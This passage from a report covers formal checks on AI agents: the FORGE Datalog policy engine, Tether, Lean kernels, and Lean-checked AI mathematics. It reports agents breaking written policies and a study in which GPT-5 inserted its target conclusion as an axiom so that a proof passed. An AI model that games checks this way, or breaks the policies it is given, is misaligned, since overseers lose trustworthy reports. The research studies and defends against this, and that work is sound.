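The reviewer may then open the email and find no prices in it. The derivation is still valid, because `depends` means only that one event may have influenced another. FORGE is designed to err toward extra dependencies rather than missing ones. Under these rules, an extra dependency can block a harmless email, but a missing one could release a harmful email.

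### When something has not happened

Other rules block an action because a required step is missing. In a demonstration with a coding assistant, Palumbo and colleagues required a security scan of every edit before the assistant could push code, that is, copy it to a shared repository. Simplified, the rules are

```
covered(E)   :- edit(E), passed_scan(S), rests_on(S, E).
uncovered(E) :- edit(E), not covered(E).
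deny(A)      :- push(A), uncovered(E).
```

Here `rests_on` means "depends on, directly or through other events", so a scan that ran before an edit does not cover that edit. Under these rules, a dependency can help the assistant get permission to act, so an extra one could allow a push that FORGE should have blocked.

The order of evaluation matters because of the `not`. If Datalog evaluated all three rules at once, it might derive that an edit is uncovered before it had used the scan, and no later round would withdraw that conclusion. Datalog therefore uses stratified negation, which evaluates rules in layers, or strata, and finishes `covered` before starting `uncovered`. Stratification rules out circular definitions such as "p if not q" together with "q if not p", which have two equally good solutions, one containing p and the other containing q.

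In the demonstration, the assistant wrote a search page that passed its ordinary tests but contained a security flaw. FORGE blocked the push and reported the missing scan. The assistant then ran the scan, fixed the flaw it revealed, and pushed the code. Without the rule, the assistant would have published the code unscanned.

Finally, FORGE turns the derived facts into a verdict. If they include `deny` for an action, FORGE blocks it, whatever else they include. If they include only `allow`, FORGE releases it, and if they include neither, it follows the operator's default setting. Unlike a new XCON rule, which could outrank an old one, a new `allow` rule therefore cannot outrank an existing prohibition.

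Datalog suits this task because the agent has to wait for each decision, and Datalog evaluation always ends. For a fixed policy, its running time grows only polynomially with the number of facts. Stratified rules also have exactly one result. In the customer-service tests, with 32 agents working at once, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds at the server and 0.72 milliseconds from the agent's side, while an average airline task took more than a minute.

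### Customer service and drug safety

These tests used τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer conversations in which the agent has to follow a written policy hundreds of lines long. Three models each handled 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, four times with FORGE and four times without. Their instructions included the policy either way. The table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded.

| Model | Airline, without | Airline, with | Retail, without | Retail, with |
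|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5 | 86.0 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0 | 77.5 | 82.9 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5 | 81.0 | 87.5 | 87.3 |
| Average | 74.7 | 81.5 | 86.3 | 87.4 |

The airline average rose by 6.8 points, or about 41 more successes in 600 runs, most of them from GPT-5.2. Retail gained about 15 more successes in 1,368 runs, which could be due to chance.

Blocking actions can raise the success rate because an agent that breaks the policy often fails the task anyway. FORGE gives the agent a reason for each refusal, so the agent can try something else. Of the 93 airline calls that FORGE blocked, 42 were attempts to cancel a booking without confirming that the policy allowed it, and 22 added bags that the customer had not requested. FORGE blocked at least one call in 33 of the 150 combinations of airline task and model, and success in those rose from 38.6%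 without FORGE to 69.7% with it. In the other 117, success was 84.8% either way.

The success rate also understates FORGE's benefit. τ²-Bench grades mainly the final state of the company's database, so an agent can break a rule and still receive full marks if the database ends up correct. In 17 retail runs without FORGE, the agent looked up product information before verifying the customer's identity, and 13 of those runs received full marks. The Datalog policy forbids such lookups, so FORGE would have blocked them.

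The drug-safety trials used MALADE, a group of five agents that assess whether a type of drug affects a health outcome. One agent fetches drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration, and the policy requires it to get a supervisor's approval in every session before it fetches anything. In 15 trials without FORGE, the agent fetched labels without approval 40 times and broke the policy in every trial. With FORGE, it also made 40 such attempts, but none succeeded, and each time the agent then obtained approval. All 15 assessments were correct both with and without FORGE. FORGE increased the average trial time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds.

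The result is clear, but the test was easy because the labels are public and FORGE's refusal included an instruction to keep requesting approval until it was granted. The trials show that FORGE can make agents carry out steps in the required order, but not that the approval step would have stopped a request that should be refused.

### What cautious rules cost

On other tasks, the rules prevented much of the agent's legitimate work. Palumbo and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel and office work, and repeated the set five times. They compared two policies. The stricter one, taken from an earlier system called FIDES, blocks every consequential action once the agent has read any untrusted text. It also restricts where confidential data may go.

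The more detailed policy checks the particulars of each action, such as whether the recipient's address came from the user's request or the company's own records, and whether the user asked for that kind of action. If the user tells the agent to delete the largest file, the rules identify it from the file listing and block the deletion of any other.

| Policy | Tasks completed, % | Completed after a refusal |
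|---|---|---|
| No rules | 83.7 | |
| Detailed | 62.5 | 36 of 151 |
| Strict | 33.2 | 10 of 287 |

The strict policy prevented the agent from completing about half of all tasks, and the detailed one about a fifth. In separate runs where outside text was meant to misdirect the agent, the attacks succeeded 14.1% of the time without rules and less than 1% of the time with either policy, so the strict policy was not measurably safer than the detailed one.

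Agents recovered from refusals far less often here than in customer service, where 52 of the 68 airline runs with a refusal still succeeded. An airline agent that forgets to ask for confirmation can go back and ask, but once an agent has read an outside document, it may have no way to complete the task under the strict policy.

### What the guarantee assumes

FORGE guarantees that an action never takes effect if the policy derives `deny` for it. This guarantee holds only if engineers have connected every relevant tool and channel to FORGE, because FORGE can block only what passes through it. The recorded facts must also be true, and the policy must match what its authors intended.

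A single missing fact can undo the protection. If nobody has labelled the price list as confidential, `sensitive(e5)` is absent, the rules never derive `secret(e6)`, and the email goes out. The lasagne was wrongly treated as safe for the same reason. In the rules for pushing code, however, a missing record of a scan blocks the push. Rule writers can therefore make missing facts block an action by requiring evidence that it is safe, rather than evidence that it is dangerous. But as the strict policy showed, cautious rules can also block harmless actions.

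Some facts come from a language model's judgment. In another demonstration, a personal assistant had to tell its owner's manager when the owner was free without revealing why the owner was busy at other times. One rule used a language model to check whether the reply gave reasons. The rule blocked a draft that mentioned doctor's appointments and released a second draft that listed only times. Datalog reasons exactly from the model's verdict, but if the model misses a reason, the private detail gets out.

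*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) replaces such yes-or-no facts with probabilities. In its example, an agent runs a redaction tool on file A to remove sensitive data, combines the result with file B and tries to send the combined file to another company. A classifier estimates a probability of 0.9 that A is sensitive and 0.2 that B is. The redaction tool has a 0.1 probability of failing. The combined file is sensitive if B is sensitive, or if A is sensitive and the redaction failed.

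If FORGE counted anything below 50% as false, it would record that the redaction worked and that B is clean, and would release the file. If the three chances are independent, the risk is

0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272

But they may not be independent. The tool might fail only on the kind of data that A contains, which would raise the first figure to 0.1. If that never happened when B was also sensitive, the total would be 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use this worst case of 30%, so a company that blocks anything at 30% or above would stop the file. If the company assumed independence, it would release the file. An exact worst case takes too long to compute for a large record, so they use a faster method that can overestimate the risk but never underestimate it. The bound still depends on the accuracy of the input probabilities.

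FORGE enforces only the policy rules that somebody has encoded. The written customer-service policies allow only one tool call at a time, but the Datalog versions omit this rule. The airline agents made several calls at once in about 34% of the turns in which they used tools, and FORGE did not change this.

A policy can also forbid too much. A language model translated the airline's policy into Datalog five times. On 15 test runs, two of the translations did as well as the handwritten version, and the worst succeeded in only 10. The main fault was a rule that required an approved reason for every cancellation, although the airline requires one only when the customer relies on travel insurance. The recorded examples used to check that translation included no cancellation that should have been allowed, so a rule that blocked every cancellation in them appeared correct.

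### Verifying the engine

The Datalog engine could make a mistake even if the facts are true and the policy is good. FORGE uses Soufflé, a fast engine, and the optimisations that make such engines fast also make them hard to verify. In *Verifying Datalog Reasoning with Lean*, Tantow, Gerlach and colleagues check each result instead of the engine. The engine writes out its derivation as a certificate. A separate program, which they proved correct in Lean, then confirms that each step applies one of the rules and that each branch ends in a known fact. In one test, this program checked 1,000 conclusions about medical terms in less than half a second. They used a different engine, Nemo, but Soufflé can produce derivations too.

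A derivation can certify that FORGE was right to block an email. But FORGE often allows an email only because it derived no reason to block it, and a derivation cannot show that no such reason exists. For rules without negation, a set of facts can serve as the certificate instead. If the set contains every recorded fact, is closed under the rules and does not contain `deny(e6)`, then `deny(e6)` does not follow, because any set that meets the first two conditions contains the least fixed point, which is the set of all facts that follow. Tantow and colleagues include a basic version of this test but have not yet optimised it for large sets.

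In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) wrote the policy engine itself in Lean. They proved that adding a permissive rule cannot lift a denial, that the order of the rules makes no difference, and that a blocked action leaves the security record unchanged. They also proved seven properties of one policy, using a language model to write the proofs and Lean to check them. These properties hold for sequences of actions of any length, whereas a FORGE derivation concerns a single action.

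One of the seven is that an agent never obtains secret data. Tether labels every file Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, in rising order of confidentiality. The agent also has a label, which rises to match the most confidential data it has read. Only reading a file or receiving data from a network can raise it, and the policy denies both when the source is Secret. So if the agent's label starts at Sensitive or below, no single action can raise it to Secret, and by induction no sequence of actions can either.

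Tether is for agents that run commands on a computer, where the text of a command may not reveal what it will do. It runs each command on a disposable copy of the file system and observes what the command reads, writes and tries to send. It translates these observations into actions of 11 abstract types, such as "read" and "copy", and keeps the command's changes only if the policy allows every action. If an agent uploads a status report, copies a confidential inventory into it and then runs the same upload command again, Tether allows the first upload but blocks the second, because copying the inventory into the report gave the report the inventory's label.

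The translation from observations to abstract actions remains part of the trusted base. Sistla and colleagues did not prove it correct, but they tested it on randomly generated chains of file operations with known correct outcomes and fixed the errors they found.

On two collections of recorded programming and system administration work, Tether wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. Fifty of these involved editing protected files when the task had not called for it, which a careful administrator might also have wanted to stop. Another 17 involved commands such as searching the whole disk, which opens confidential files even if the agent never uses their contents. Tether stopped all 344 harmful runs. A language model monitor given the same policy in its instructions had fewer false alarms (3.5%) but missed 37 harmful runs.

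These figures somewhat overstate Tether's performance, because Sistla and colleagues refined the policy on runs from the same collections and counted only runs in which Tether could follow every action. They also estimate that no formal monitor could judge 28.2% of the runs in one collection and 22.1% in the other, because the harm lies in the content of what the agent writes. For example, a rule can establish that an agent may edit a file, but someone still has to read the edit to judge its quality.

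## Lean proofs of theorems and of everyday arguments

The Datalog certificates and Tether's security proofs depend on Lean to check reasoning by people, engines or models. Mathematicians use Lean the same way, and in the autumn of 2026 they faced hundreds of new theorems that language models had proved. Lean establishes that a conclusion follows from certain definitions and axioms. Experts have written and reviewed many of the definitions used in mathematics over years, but a language model that uses Lean for an argument about everyday life usually has to make up its own.

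### What the kernel checks

Part of the kitchen's reasoning about Ana looks like this in Lean:

```
axiom Dish       : Type
axiom lasagne    : Dish
axiom HasCashews : Dish → Prop
axiom Unsafe     : Dish → Prop

axiom fact : HasCashews lasagne
axiom rule : ∀ d : Dish, HasCashews d → Unsafe d

theorem answer : Unsafe lasagne := rule lasagne fact
```

The first four lines introduce the vocabulary, and the next two give a fact and a rule. All six are axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. In the last line, the theorem comes before `:=` and its proof comes after.

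Lean treats the rule as a function that takes a dish and a proof that the dish has cashews, and returns a proof that the dish is unsafe. The kernel works out what the expression `rule lasagne fact` proves. Applying the rule to the lasagne gives "if the lasagne has cashews, it is unsafe". Applying that to the fact gives "the lasagne is unsafe", which matches the theorem, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the fact were about the risotto, it would not match the condition "the lasagne has cashews", and the kernel would reject the proof.

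Few people write such expressions by hand for a serious theorem. They use programs called tactics, which search for steps and build the expression, or they use a language model. Neither the tactics nor the model has to be reliable, because the kernel checks the finished expression. Freer and Subramanian (2026) therefore describe Lean in *Lecture 14* as a natural fit for mathematics done with AI.

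Four things remain in the trusted base: the theorem's statement, the definitions it uses, any added axioms, and the kernel. The axioms are the easiest to inspect. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and Naskrecki's *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* teaches it as a way to audit a proof. For `answer` it lists all six. For an ordinary mathematical theorem it should list at most three standard ones. It also reveals an unfinished proof, where the placeholder `sorry` stands in for a missing step.

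### Bugs in the kernel

A mistake in the kernel could let through a proof of something false. For years people found very few such mistakes, but AI models have become good at finding them. In August 2026, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, published accounts of two rounds of kernel bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the response, a single command that rechecks a proof with several kernels written by different people, so that a false proof would have to exploit a bug in every one.

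One of the new kernels, con-leche, comes with a proof of its own consistency. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a proof of a contradiction unless set theory itself is contradictory. The official kernel checked this proof, so in principle a bug there could have hidden a flaw in con-leche. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also contain a bug, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language, with a different compiler, and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm.

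Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a kernel bug instead of proving a theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not yet having seen an agent do this without being asked. When the mathematician Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, people used con-leche to check it. With this much redundancy, the kernel is probably now the safest part of the trusted base.

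### Reading the statement

The kernel cannot tell whether a theorem is the one its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This statement is false, although it seems to mean that no two cubes add up to a cube, and likewise for higher powers. In Lean, the natural numbers ℕ include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but its kernel will reject any attempted proof.

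A mistake that makes a statement false therefore does little harm, but one that makes it easier to prove is worse because Lean can still accept the proof. The Kakeya conjecture, for example, says that a set containing a line segment of length 1 in every direction must have the full dimension of the space around it, even though it can have zero volume. Mathematicians use several definitions of dimension, and the result for Hausdorff dimension implies the one for Minkowski dimension but not the reverse. A Lean file that used Minkowski dimension would still compile but would prove less, and a reader who saw only the word "dimension" would not notice.

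How much a person has to read depends on what Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contains. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines, and people wrote it long before there was a proof. A proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of new code because Mathlib lacks the concepts. The length of the proof matters much less. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, he did not need to read it all, though he needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to compile it.

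The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions behind the theorem's statement take up about 5,600 lines, most of them in a library that AI wrote. Xena reports that nobody Buzzard had met claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. The best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. If one of the definitions described the wrong group, the list would lack a real one, and the theorem would be false and unprovable. But the proof doesn't rule out a definition so loose that it covers extra groups, because the theorem would then be weaker and might still be provable.

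### Local smoothing and the Hirsch conjecture

In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results that a model had both found and formalized in Lean. On 6 October the company released hundreds more, introduced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Xena counts 722 papers, with Lean code for 290 theorems. In about 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper proves an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. A reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that the code covered the conjecture.

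The same release shows why it is useful to check proofs with the kernel. OpenAI retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. A reader can easily miss a sign error, but the kernel rejects any proof that depends on one.

Two of the best-known results came later. On 18 October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, and a Lean version of the proof followed the next day. The conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, and human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before. OpenAI published both versions of the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* on 26 October.

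On 24 November OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, and this proof was also checked in Lean. The conjecture is about polytopes, flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the number of edges on the shortest path between the two corners that are farthest apart. In 1957 Warren Hirsch asked whether the diameter is always at most n − d, where n is the number of sides and d the dimension. This holds for a square, whose diameter is 2 (4 − 2), and for a cube, whose diameter is 3 (6 − 3). In 2010 Francisco Santos found a polytope whose diameter exceeds the limit by about 5%. That left open the polynomial version, that a single polynomial in n and d limits the diameter of every polytope. OpenAI's model disproved it by constructing a family of polytopes whose diameters outgrow every polynomial in n and d.

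The result matters for linear programming, the standard method for problems such as scheduling and allocating resources. Its classic algorithm, the simplex method, moves from corner to corner along the edges of a polytope. The result rules out a textbook version of the method that is fast in every case. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, expects little practical effect because the software used in practice doesn't follow the edges exactly.

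Anyone could verify MGTP's multiplication tables by checking each cell. The polytopes in this construction are too large for that, since the smallest has 10^(10^19) dimensions by Huiberts's account, so people can check only the argument. Huiberts believed the result because of the Lean certificate, without having looked at the argument.

That is a reasonable use of a certificate, but it relies on Lean's definitions of polytope, edge and diameter. Suppose the definition of "edge" missed one side of a square. The corners at either end of the missing side would then be three edges apart, and the square would appear to refute Hirsch's original conjecture, which allows at most 4 − 2 = 2. The kernel would accept the proof. A person who knows geometry and can read Lean would see the error quickly, but only by reading the definition.

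### Who checked the statements

By mid-November, people had checked few of these statements systematically. Four days after the October release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. On 12 November Xena reported that this was still true for many of the papers, though Buzzard had no reason to expect any to fail. OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" for the 26 October results and organise groups to understand them. On 30 November, after the Hirsch release, Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that no person had yet verified the proofs. Kalai (2026) mentions in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that the mathematician Jesús De Loera was planning an online seminar to study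 them.

This is much less work than refereeing 57 pages, and "challenge files" could reduce it further. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, one participant asks for these files, which state a theorem using only Mathlib. Someone who knows the subject can write and review such a file once, before any proof exists. A program called Comparator then checks that a submitted proof has exactly that statement and adds no forbidden axioms. The person or program that writes the proof therefore doesn't choose the statement.

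Independent formalizations help too. In late November, a few hours apart, Anthropic and OpenAI published Lean-checked proofs that the complexity classes VP and VNP are different. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that this settles a 1979 conjecture and that many experts saw it as a step towards the P versus NP problem. If the two companies' models wrote their statements separately, anyone can try to prove in Lean that the statements are equivalent. A misreading in only one statement would make such a proof impossible or at least suspicious. As with the nine translations of EU law, a misreading that both share would go unnoticed.

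### Proofs that few people understand

Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen reviews an AI proof of a problem that Yuen had worked on. The proof explains routine preparations at length, then introduces the crucial idea deep in the text without comment. Yuen would normally suspect that an author who wrote this way was hiding something. The Lean proof removes that suspicion, but Yuen still complains, "Yes, there's a Lean proof. But that doesn't give me any understanding."

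Lean can help people understand a proof if they formalize it themselves. Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had "small lingering doubts" about a difficult theorem of his own, and a team led by Johan Commelin formalized it. According to slides from Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, and with only minor corrections. Scholze said that Lean had helped them find their way through a "thick jungle". After each step, people could see from the kernel's check whether they had understood that step correctly. If a model writes the whole formalization overnight, the model gets that guidance instead of the people who download the result.

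Language models can also help mathematicians use Lean who could not have used it before. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) uses a model to formalize Taylor's own papers. Taylor already understands the theorems and knows what their statements should be, so Lean checks the part Taylor is most likely to get wrong, which is the proof.

OpenAI describes its manuscripts as "raw research data" that people have yet to turn into understanding. The certificate may be enough for someone who only needs to know whether the polynomial Hirsch conjecture holds, once an expert has read the statement. People need understanding to extend a proof, or to notice that a theorem with an impressive name is weaker than it sounds.

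### When the model writes the premises

Everyday arguments have no equivalent of Mathlib. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, two models from 2025, on 303 short reasoning problems in English. Each problem lists some premises and a conclusion, and the model has to decide whether the conclusion is true or false. Most problems also allow the answer "uncertain". The model translates the premises into Lean axioms and the conclusion into a theorem, then tries to prove the theorem or its negation. If Lean reports an error, the model can revise its attempt.

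A model that controls the axioms can prove anything. It can add a premise missing from the text, leave out a condition, or write two contradictory axioms, from which every statement follows. Kim and colleagues call such a fault formalization gaming when it enables a proof that a faithful translation would not have allowed. Their definition depends on the outcome, not on what the model intended.

They first had the models write axioms, theorem and proof in a single pass, and tried to provoke gaming. In some runs they told the model which answer to prove, once "true" and once "false" for each problem, though it could also report failure. In others they added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. If the premises are consistent, a faithful translation allows at most one of the two proofs, so a model that proves both may have translated the problem unfaithfully.

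Between 87% and 99% of the single-pass outputs compiled. The models showed little sign of gaming and usually reported failure when they could not prove the requested answer. A language model judged that 95 of 124 wrong answers rested on faithful translations. The hint may have made unfaithful translations more common among wrong answers. They accounted for 17 of 49 with the hint and 12 of 75 without it, but these numbers are small.

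Some of the warnings concerned faults in the test itself, a widely used collection of problems called FOLIO. In seven problems the premises contradicted each other, so the models could prove both answers. In one of these, James both works and does not work in the lab. An eighth problem had the wrong official answer. These faults had remained after a revision of FOLIO. Lean helped to expose them, much as the solver exposed the conflict in Ryanair's refund rules.

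### Two stages and 107 added axioms

Separating translation from proof seems an obvious safeguard. In a second design, the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, with `sorry` in place of a proof. It then received its own translation back, along with the original text and an instruction to supply the proof without changing anything else. The separation made the results worse:

| Model and problems | Accuracy, one pass, % | Accuracy, two stages, % | "True" or "false" answers that were right, one pass, % | The same, two stages, % |
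|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, FOLIO | 85.3 | 69.9 | 93.8 | 70.5 |
| GPT-5, Multi-LogiEval | 72.2 | 59.1 | 98.2 | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, FOLIO | 86.6 | 76.4 | 93.9 | 78.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Multi-LogiEval | 70.5 | 65.7 | 96.7 | 82.8 |

GPT-5 added an axiom during the second stage in 107 of its 909 two-stage runs, or about 12%. Kim and colleagues classified 105 of these cases. In 59, the new axiom was the conclusion itself, like the hollow Prolog program that set Louise's cakes to 10. In another 17 it was common knowledge that the text left out, in 13 it had no basis, and in 12 it contradicted the other axioms. GPT-5 tended to add axioms after failed attempts. On problems where it added an axiom in only some runs, those runs averaged 2.06 attempts and the others 1.31.

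The experiment's design probably caused many of these additions. In the second stage, the model was asked to prove a fixed theorem, and the only example it was given showed a successful proof. But for 131 of the 203 FOLIO problems the right answer is "false" or "uncertain", so a faithful translation of the conclusion usually has no proof. The model could not change its translation, and even if it answered "uncertain" it still had to submit complete code. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this may have pushed the model to be unfaithful. The 107 runs therefore suggest that GPT-5 will fill a gap with an axiom when the instructions leave it no honest way to finish, but they are only weak evidence that it games Lean whenever it can.

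DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom in only one run, but it was not much more reliable than GPT-5. On FOLIO problems whose correct answer is "uncertain", DeepSeek-R1 proved a definite answer in 55 two-stage runs and 12 runs of the basic one-pass design, compared with 90 and 13 for GPT-5. Most of DeepSeek-R1's mistakes came from mistranslating the premises in the first stage.

### Medals in Tokyo

Case 177, from FOLIO, shows both faults. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo. The conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympic Games, which took place in Tokyo. The official answer is "true".

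GPT-5 used one relation for winning in a place and another for winning at an event:

```
axiom P3     : WonMostMedalsInLocation US Tokyo
theorem goal : WonMostMedalsInEvent US LastOlympics := sorry
```

The names are only labels to Lean, as `isLowSeason` was to the solver, so nothing connects the two relations. The proof needs a bridging rule, that if an event took place somewhere, whoever won the most medals in that place won the most at that event. In the second stage, GPT-5 did not add this rule. It added the conclusion, here with a made-up name for the axiom:

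```
axiom P3     : WonMostMedalsInLocation US Tokyo
axiom extra  : WonMostMedalsInEvent US LastOlympics
theorem goal : WonMostMedalsInEvent US LastOlympics := extra
```

The kernel accepted the proof. GPT-5 then acknowledged that the axiom was illegitimate and answered "uncertain". This answer counted as a mistake, but the proof would not have misled anyone who read the answer.

DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise so that it was already about the Games:

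```
axiom usMedals : wonMostMedals US lastOlympic
theorem goal   : wonMostMedals US lastOlympic := usMedals
```

The premise and the conclusion are now the same statement, so the proof just repeats the premise. The model wrote in its chain of thought that this reading "would make the theorem trivial", but used it anyway. Its answer, "true", was correct.

Kim and colleagues classify this translation as unfaithful, but it may be closer to what the sentence means. Just after a mention of the Games, a reader takes "in Tokyo" to mean "at those Games". The bridging rule is false if taken literally. Tokyo also hosted the Olympics in 1964, when the Soviet Union won 96 medals and the United States 90. Together with the premise, the rule would imply that the United States won the most medals that year too. The better objection to DeepSeek-R1's version is that it hides an inference. The only reasoning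 the problem requires is the step from the place to the event, and DeepSeek-R1 made that step during translation, where Lean could not check it and a reader of the proof would not see it.

### Why one fault shows and the other does not

A simple program can catch what GPT-5 did by comparing the axioms before and after the second stage and reporting any new line, without interpreting it. With DeepSeek-R1, the two sets of axioms are identical because the fault was there from the start. To find it, someone has to compare the Lean code with the English sentence and judge whether they mean the same thing.

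Kim and colleagues gave that job to Claude Opus 4.5, which missed the fault in Case 177. It missed another in a problem about "a design by Max", which DeepSeek-R1 had translated as a design that Max adores. When they checked a sample of 50 of its judgments by hand, they found six mistakes it had overlooked and some correct translations it had flagged as wrong. The low rate of gaming in the single-pass runs depends partly on this judge, so some unfaithful translations may have gone undetected, particularly where the final answer was right.

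Other checks might have helped. In both of DeepSeek-R1's cases, the questionable reading appeared in the chain of thought, where a person or a monitor could have questioned it. In Case 177, the command `#print axioms` would also show that the proof never uses the premise that the Games took place in Tokyo, which is odd for an argument that seems to depend on it. Repeated translation, which Amazon's service relies on, might also help. A model translated "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" as a claim about at least one person in one run and about everyone in another. But as with the versions of EU law, somebody has to decide which names mean the same thing before the translations can be compared.

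Mathematics is easier mainly because its definitions are shared. `WonMostMedalsInLocation` has no definition, and no other argument uses it, so a mistaken use of it has no consequences elsewhere. Many theorems use Mathlib's definition of a prime number, so if it were wrong, some familiar fact about primes would become impossible to prove, and somebody would notice. Mathematicians also rarely need new axioms, so an added one stands out in the list. In an everyday argument, every premise is an axiom, and an invented one looks like all the others.

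Mathematics loses some of this advantage when AI writes the definitions too, as it did for most of the exceptional groups in Axiom's theorem. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome large-scale formalization but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), the work of 32 mathematicians, recommends that experts in each subject guide the building of shared libraries. Correcting a definition in such a library corrects it for every theorem that uses it, whereas correcting a premise about medals in Tokyo fixes only one argument.

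## Programs delivered with proofs, and proposals to guarantee safety

To prove a program correct, someone first has to write a specification, a formal statement of what the program should do. Parts of the specification can use shared definitions, as in mathematics, but the rest is new for each program, like the premises of an everyday argument. Some researchers want to prove that an AI system's actions will not cause harm, which also requires a formal description of the world it acts in.

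### A sorting program that returns nothing

A specification usually has a precondition, which defines the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which defines the correct outputs for each input. A proof of correctness covers every input that meets the precondition, while tests cover only the inputs somebody tries.

Suppose the postcondition for a sorting program requires only that the output is in order. This Prolog program meets it:

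```
sort(Input, []).
```

The program returns an empty list whatever it receives. The proof is trivial, since an empty list contains no two items in the wrong order. Kowalski's definition of sorting also required the output to be a permutation of the input, and this specification leaves that out. Half-hearted repairs let other wrong answers through. For the input [2, 1, 2], the right output is [1, 2, 2], but look what passes:

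| The output must be in order and … | Wrong output that passes |
|---|---|
| (nothing else) | [] |
| have the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| also contain only items from the input | [1, 1, 1] |
| also contain every item from the input | [1, 1, 2] |

The specification excludes all of these only if it requires each item to occur equally often in the input and the output. The main step in proving that insertion sort meets such a specification is to show that inserting an item into an ordered list gives an ordered list with that one item added. Since the program starts from an empty list and inserts the items one by one, the result follows by induction.

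### Thirty-three exercises in Prolog

In *Case study*, Mesnard, Marianne and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 solve the first 33 of the Ninety-Nine Prolog Problems, a well-known set of exercises. For each problem, Claude wrote a program and tests, then stated properties of the program and proved them in LPTP, a proof checker for logic programs. Prolog can depart from logic when a program uses the cut or when the system skips the occurs check. The programs could not use the cut and ran with the occurs check on, so neither departure could undermine the proofs.

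Claude wrote 150 lines of program and about 11,800 lines of proof, or nearly 80 for each line of program. Writing a program and its tests took a few minutes, but a complete exercise took between 15 minutes and several hours. Claude generally proved the five standard properties in its instructions: that a program handles the right types of data, gives fully specified answers to fully specified questions, always finishes, has an answer, and has only one answer. It struggled to prove functional correctness, meaning that the program computes what it is supposed to.

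The first exercise, finding the last element of a list, shows the difference:

```
my_last(X, [X]).
my_last(X, [_|L]) :- my_last(X, L).
```

The second rule skips the first element and looks for the last element of the remaining list, L. Claude proved seven properties without a hint, including that every non-empty list has exactly one answer and that the answer is in the list. But a program that checked its input was a list and then returned the first element would also have all seven properties. Mesnard and colleagues had to ask how `my_last` relates to `append`, which joins two lists. Claude then proved that X is the last element of a list exactly when the list consists of some front part joined to [X].

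For the hardest exercise, breaking a number into prime factors, they described the properties they wanted in ordinary language, and Claude formalized and proved them. The properties were that the factors are prime, they are in ascending order, they multiply to the original number, and every positive number has exactly one such list. The multiplication condition serves the same purpose as requiring a sorting program's output to be a permutation of its input. Without it, a program that always returned an empty list would have all the other properties.

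Claude also wrote the Prolog definitions of "ascending order" and "product" that these theorems use, so a reader has to check the definitions too. Mesnard and colleagues examined every file by hand, which is feasible for short exercises. They leave open whether the approach would work for larger programs.

### Correct code, wrong specification

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models write specifications without such hints. For each of 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition website, models had to turn the English description into a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, which verifies Rust programs.

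One of their examples, simpler than the actual tasks, asks for the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, or −1 if the number is absent. They give four faulty specifications:

| Fault | Test that reveals it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
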